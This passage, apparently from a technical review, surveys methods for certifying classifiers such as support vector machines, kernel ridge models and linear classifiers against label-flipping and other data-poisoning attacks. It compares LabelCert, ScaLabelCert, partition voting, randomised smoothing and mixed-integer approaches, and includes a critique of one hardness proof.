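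A small C can make the model less accurate, because the weights become a sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels. Suppose nine training points have y x = (1, 3) and a tenth has y x = (1, −1). The sum is (10, 26), which gives the tenth point a negative margin, even though the weights (1, 0) would classify all ten correctly. The threshold for C is usually lower for larger training sets, because each row of the kernel matrix has more entries. Once C is below the threshold, reducing it further does not change the predictions, so it affects neither robustness nor accuracy.

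Mohgaonkar and colleagues used cross-validation on CIFAR-10 to see how accuracy varies with C. They describe accuracy below the threshold as competitive, but don't quantify the loss of accuracy in their discussion. On MNIST, the threshold for their kernel was around 100, so the condition leaves a wide choice of C.

### Ridge regression and CIFAR-10

Kernel ridge regression doesn't need a small C, because its predictions are linear in the labels for any penalty. The score on a test point is Σ y_i e_i, where e_i is entry i of (K + λI)⁻¹k_t and k_t holds the kernel values between the test point and the training points. The same greedy search gives an exact certificate if e_i replaces K_ti in the contributions. But computing e_i requires the whole kernel matrix, which has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

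With several classes, the search considers each rival of the predicted class in turn. If K_ti is positive, changing a label from the predicted class to the rival narrows the gap between their scores by 2K_ti, and changing it from a third class to the rival narrows the gap by K_ti. The search picks the largest reductions until the rival overtakes the predicted class, and the smallest number of flips over all rivals gives the certificate. A third class might have the highest score by then, but making that class overtake the predicted class would take no more flips, so the minimum is still correct.

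For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed features with SimCLR, which learns from images without using their labels, so flipped labels couldn't affect the features. The classifier was an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. Apart from any bias terms, the tangent kernel of such a network is a multiple of the ordinary inner product, so the certified model is in effect a linear classifier on the SimCLR features.

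With the hinge loss and a small C, a single such model still had certificates for some test images at 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the training labels. LabelCert, by contrast, is practical only up to a few hundred training points. Each certificate at 1,000 flips covers a single prediction, so the attacker may choose a different 1,000 labels for each test image. ScaLabelCert has no collective version.

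### Voting and smoothing

Partition voting, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues credit to Levine and Feizi (2021), can certify models of any kind. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and predicts by majority vote. The division must not depend on the labels, so that flipping a label can't move a point to another part and affects only one vote.

If we don't know how the models work, we have to assume that a single flipped label can change a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original class. Changing three votes only makes a 5 to 5 tie, so an attacker has to change four, and three flips can't change the prediction. However robust the models are, this method can't certify more flips than half the number of parts. With 1,000 parts the limit is 500, and each model trained on CIFAR-10 gets only 50 images.

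EnsembleCert, which appears in the same paper as ScaLabelCert, replaces the assumption with each model's own certificate. If each of the eight majority voters in the example takes at least 20 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 80 flips, so the vote survives 79. When some models take more flips to change than others, the attacker picks the combination of votes that needs the fewest flips in total. With several classes, moving a vote from the leader to the rival closes the gap by two, and moving it to a third class closes the gap by one. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem and takes time proportional to the square of the number of models for each rival class. With more than two classes, finding the exact minimum number of flips that moves a model's vote to a particular class is NP-hard, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds,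 which nearly coincided in the experiments.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the number of label flips at which half of the correctly classified test images are still classified correctly. The table shows their results for kernel ridge regression with a strong penalty.

| Data | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, λ = 100 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST, λ = 0.1 | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

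The pattern reverses when the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the number of flips rises almost in proportion to the number of parts. Each model is then unstable enough for a few flips to change its vote, so most of the protection comes from having many models.

In their comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel ridge model had a certified accuracy close to 80 per cent at a number of flips where the best vote's was zero. Partitioning may therefore be a poor choice for a model that is robust by itself and has an exact certificate. Most neural networks in use have no such certificate, and the standard vote has an advantage for them because its guarantee holds at any network width.

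Randomised smoothing protects a different kind of classifier. In the version by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), as Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it, the defender considers a linear classifier trained on labels that each flip at random with probability q. Let p be an upper bound on the probability that this noise changes the predicted class to another one. The smoothed prediction then survives r flips if

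r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.01, the formula gives 0.9 for q = 0.1, which certifies no flips, and 19.9 for q = 0.4, which certifies 19. Heavy noise hides the attacker's flips among random ones. But it also makes p harder to keep small, because the classifier must give the same answer even when 40 per cent of its training labels are wrong. The certificate is a lower bound and applies only to the smoothed classifier.

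### Altered inputs, single training runs and unknown learners

Predictions are harder to certify against changed inputs than against changed labels. Gosch and colleagues (2024) also combine the tangent kernel with the KKT conditions, but their attacker alters features. The problem then contains products of kernel values and the α_i, both of which vary continuously. Such products have no exact linear form, as Sabanayagam and colleagues explain, so Gosch and colleagues relax them. If the minimum of the relaxed program is positive, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the prediction may be vulnerable or the relaxation may be too loose. Their method also certifies only one prediction at a time.

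Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the tangent kernel by encoding the whole training run as a mixed-integer program. The program has variables for the altered data, the weights after every gradient step and the final predictions. Binary variables indicate which neurons are active and which training points have positive hinge loss at each step. The attacker may flip labels, shift inputs within a limit or replace whole points. The program keeps products of continuous variables as quadratic constraints, so its answer is exact if the solver finishes.

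This covers networks of finite width and training that stops before the minimum. The guarantee holds for one set of initial weights and one order of the data, in which each poisoned point takes the place of the original. Every training step adds variables, and Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate exact certification only for small, linear models. LabelCert does not need to represent these steps for a penalised linear model trained to its minimum, because the KKT conditions determine the model however it was trained.

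The approaches so far assume that the defender's training method is known. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips labels to change one prediction and knows only that the defender will use some linear classifier. The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | Attacker changes | Guarantee applies to | Exact? | Scale |
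|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | Labels | Support vector machine without intercept | Yes | Up to a few hundred labels |
| ScaLabelCert | Labels | The same with small C, or kernel ridge | Yes | All of CIFAR-10 for small C |
| Partition voting | Labels | Majority vote of any models | No | CIFAR-10 |
| Randomised smoothing | Labels | Smoothed linear classifier | No | CIFAR-10 |
| Gosch and colleagues | Inputs | Very wide networks | No | Small labelled sets |
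| Sosnin and colleagues | Inputs, labels or whole points | One training run | Yes | Small linear models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Labels | Linear classifiers that fit every label | Upper and lower bounds | 15 public data sets |

Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the attacker's label. This equals the fewest errors a linear classifier can make on the clean data while giving the test point that label. A mixed-integer program can compute this number for small data sets. For larger ones, they split the data into parts, solve each part separately and add the results. The sum is a lower bound, since a single classifier can't make fewer errors on a part than the best classifier for that part. Any linear classifier that gives the test point the attacker's label sets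 an upper bound, which is its number of errors on the clean data.

In one data set of handwritten digits, flipping two of the thousands of labels was enough to make a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4. Average robustness was as low as 3 per cent.

They prove that computing this number is NP-complete by turning a graph into a data set. Each vertex becomes a point labelled −1, with a feature of its own. Each edge becomes a point labelled +1, with the features of its two vertices and one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. Without an intercept, the extra feature's weight must then be negative. An edge point can therefore keep its label only if one of its vertices has a positive weight, which requires flipping that vertex's label. The fewest flips therefore correspond to the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, which is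 known to be hard to find.

But Gupta and colleagues allow an intercept, which makes this construction fail. Setting every weight to 0.9 and the intercept to −1 fits all the clean labels and labels the test point −1, so no graph requires any flips. Adding more all-zero inputs labelled +1 than there are vertices repairs the proof, because a negative intercept would then require flipping the labels of all these inputs.

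A more practical limitation is that the definition requires a classifier to fit every label, which regularised models often don't do. Consider linear classifiers with one feature and no intercept, and training points at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, all labelled +1. A classifier that labels x = 2 as −1 must have a negative weight, so it fits the training labels only if all five are flipped, and the robustness by this definition is five. In a support vector machine with C at most 1/45, the points' contributions are proportional to 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. Flipping only the label at 5 changes their sum from 9 to −1, which changes the prediction.
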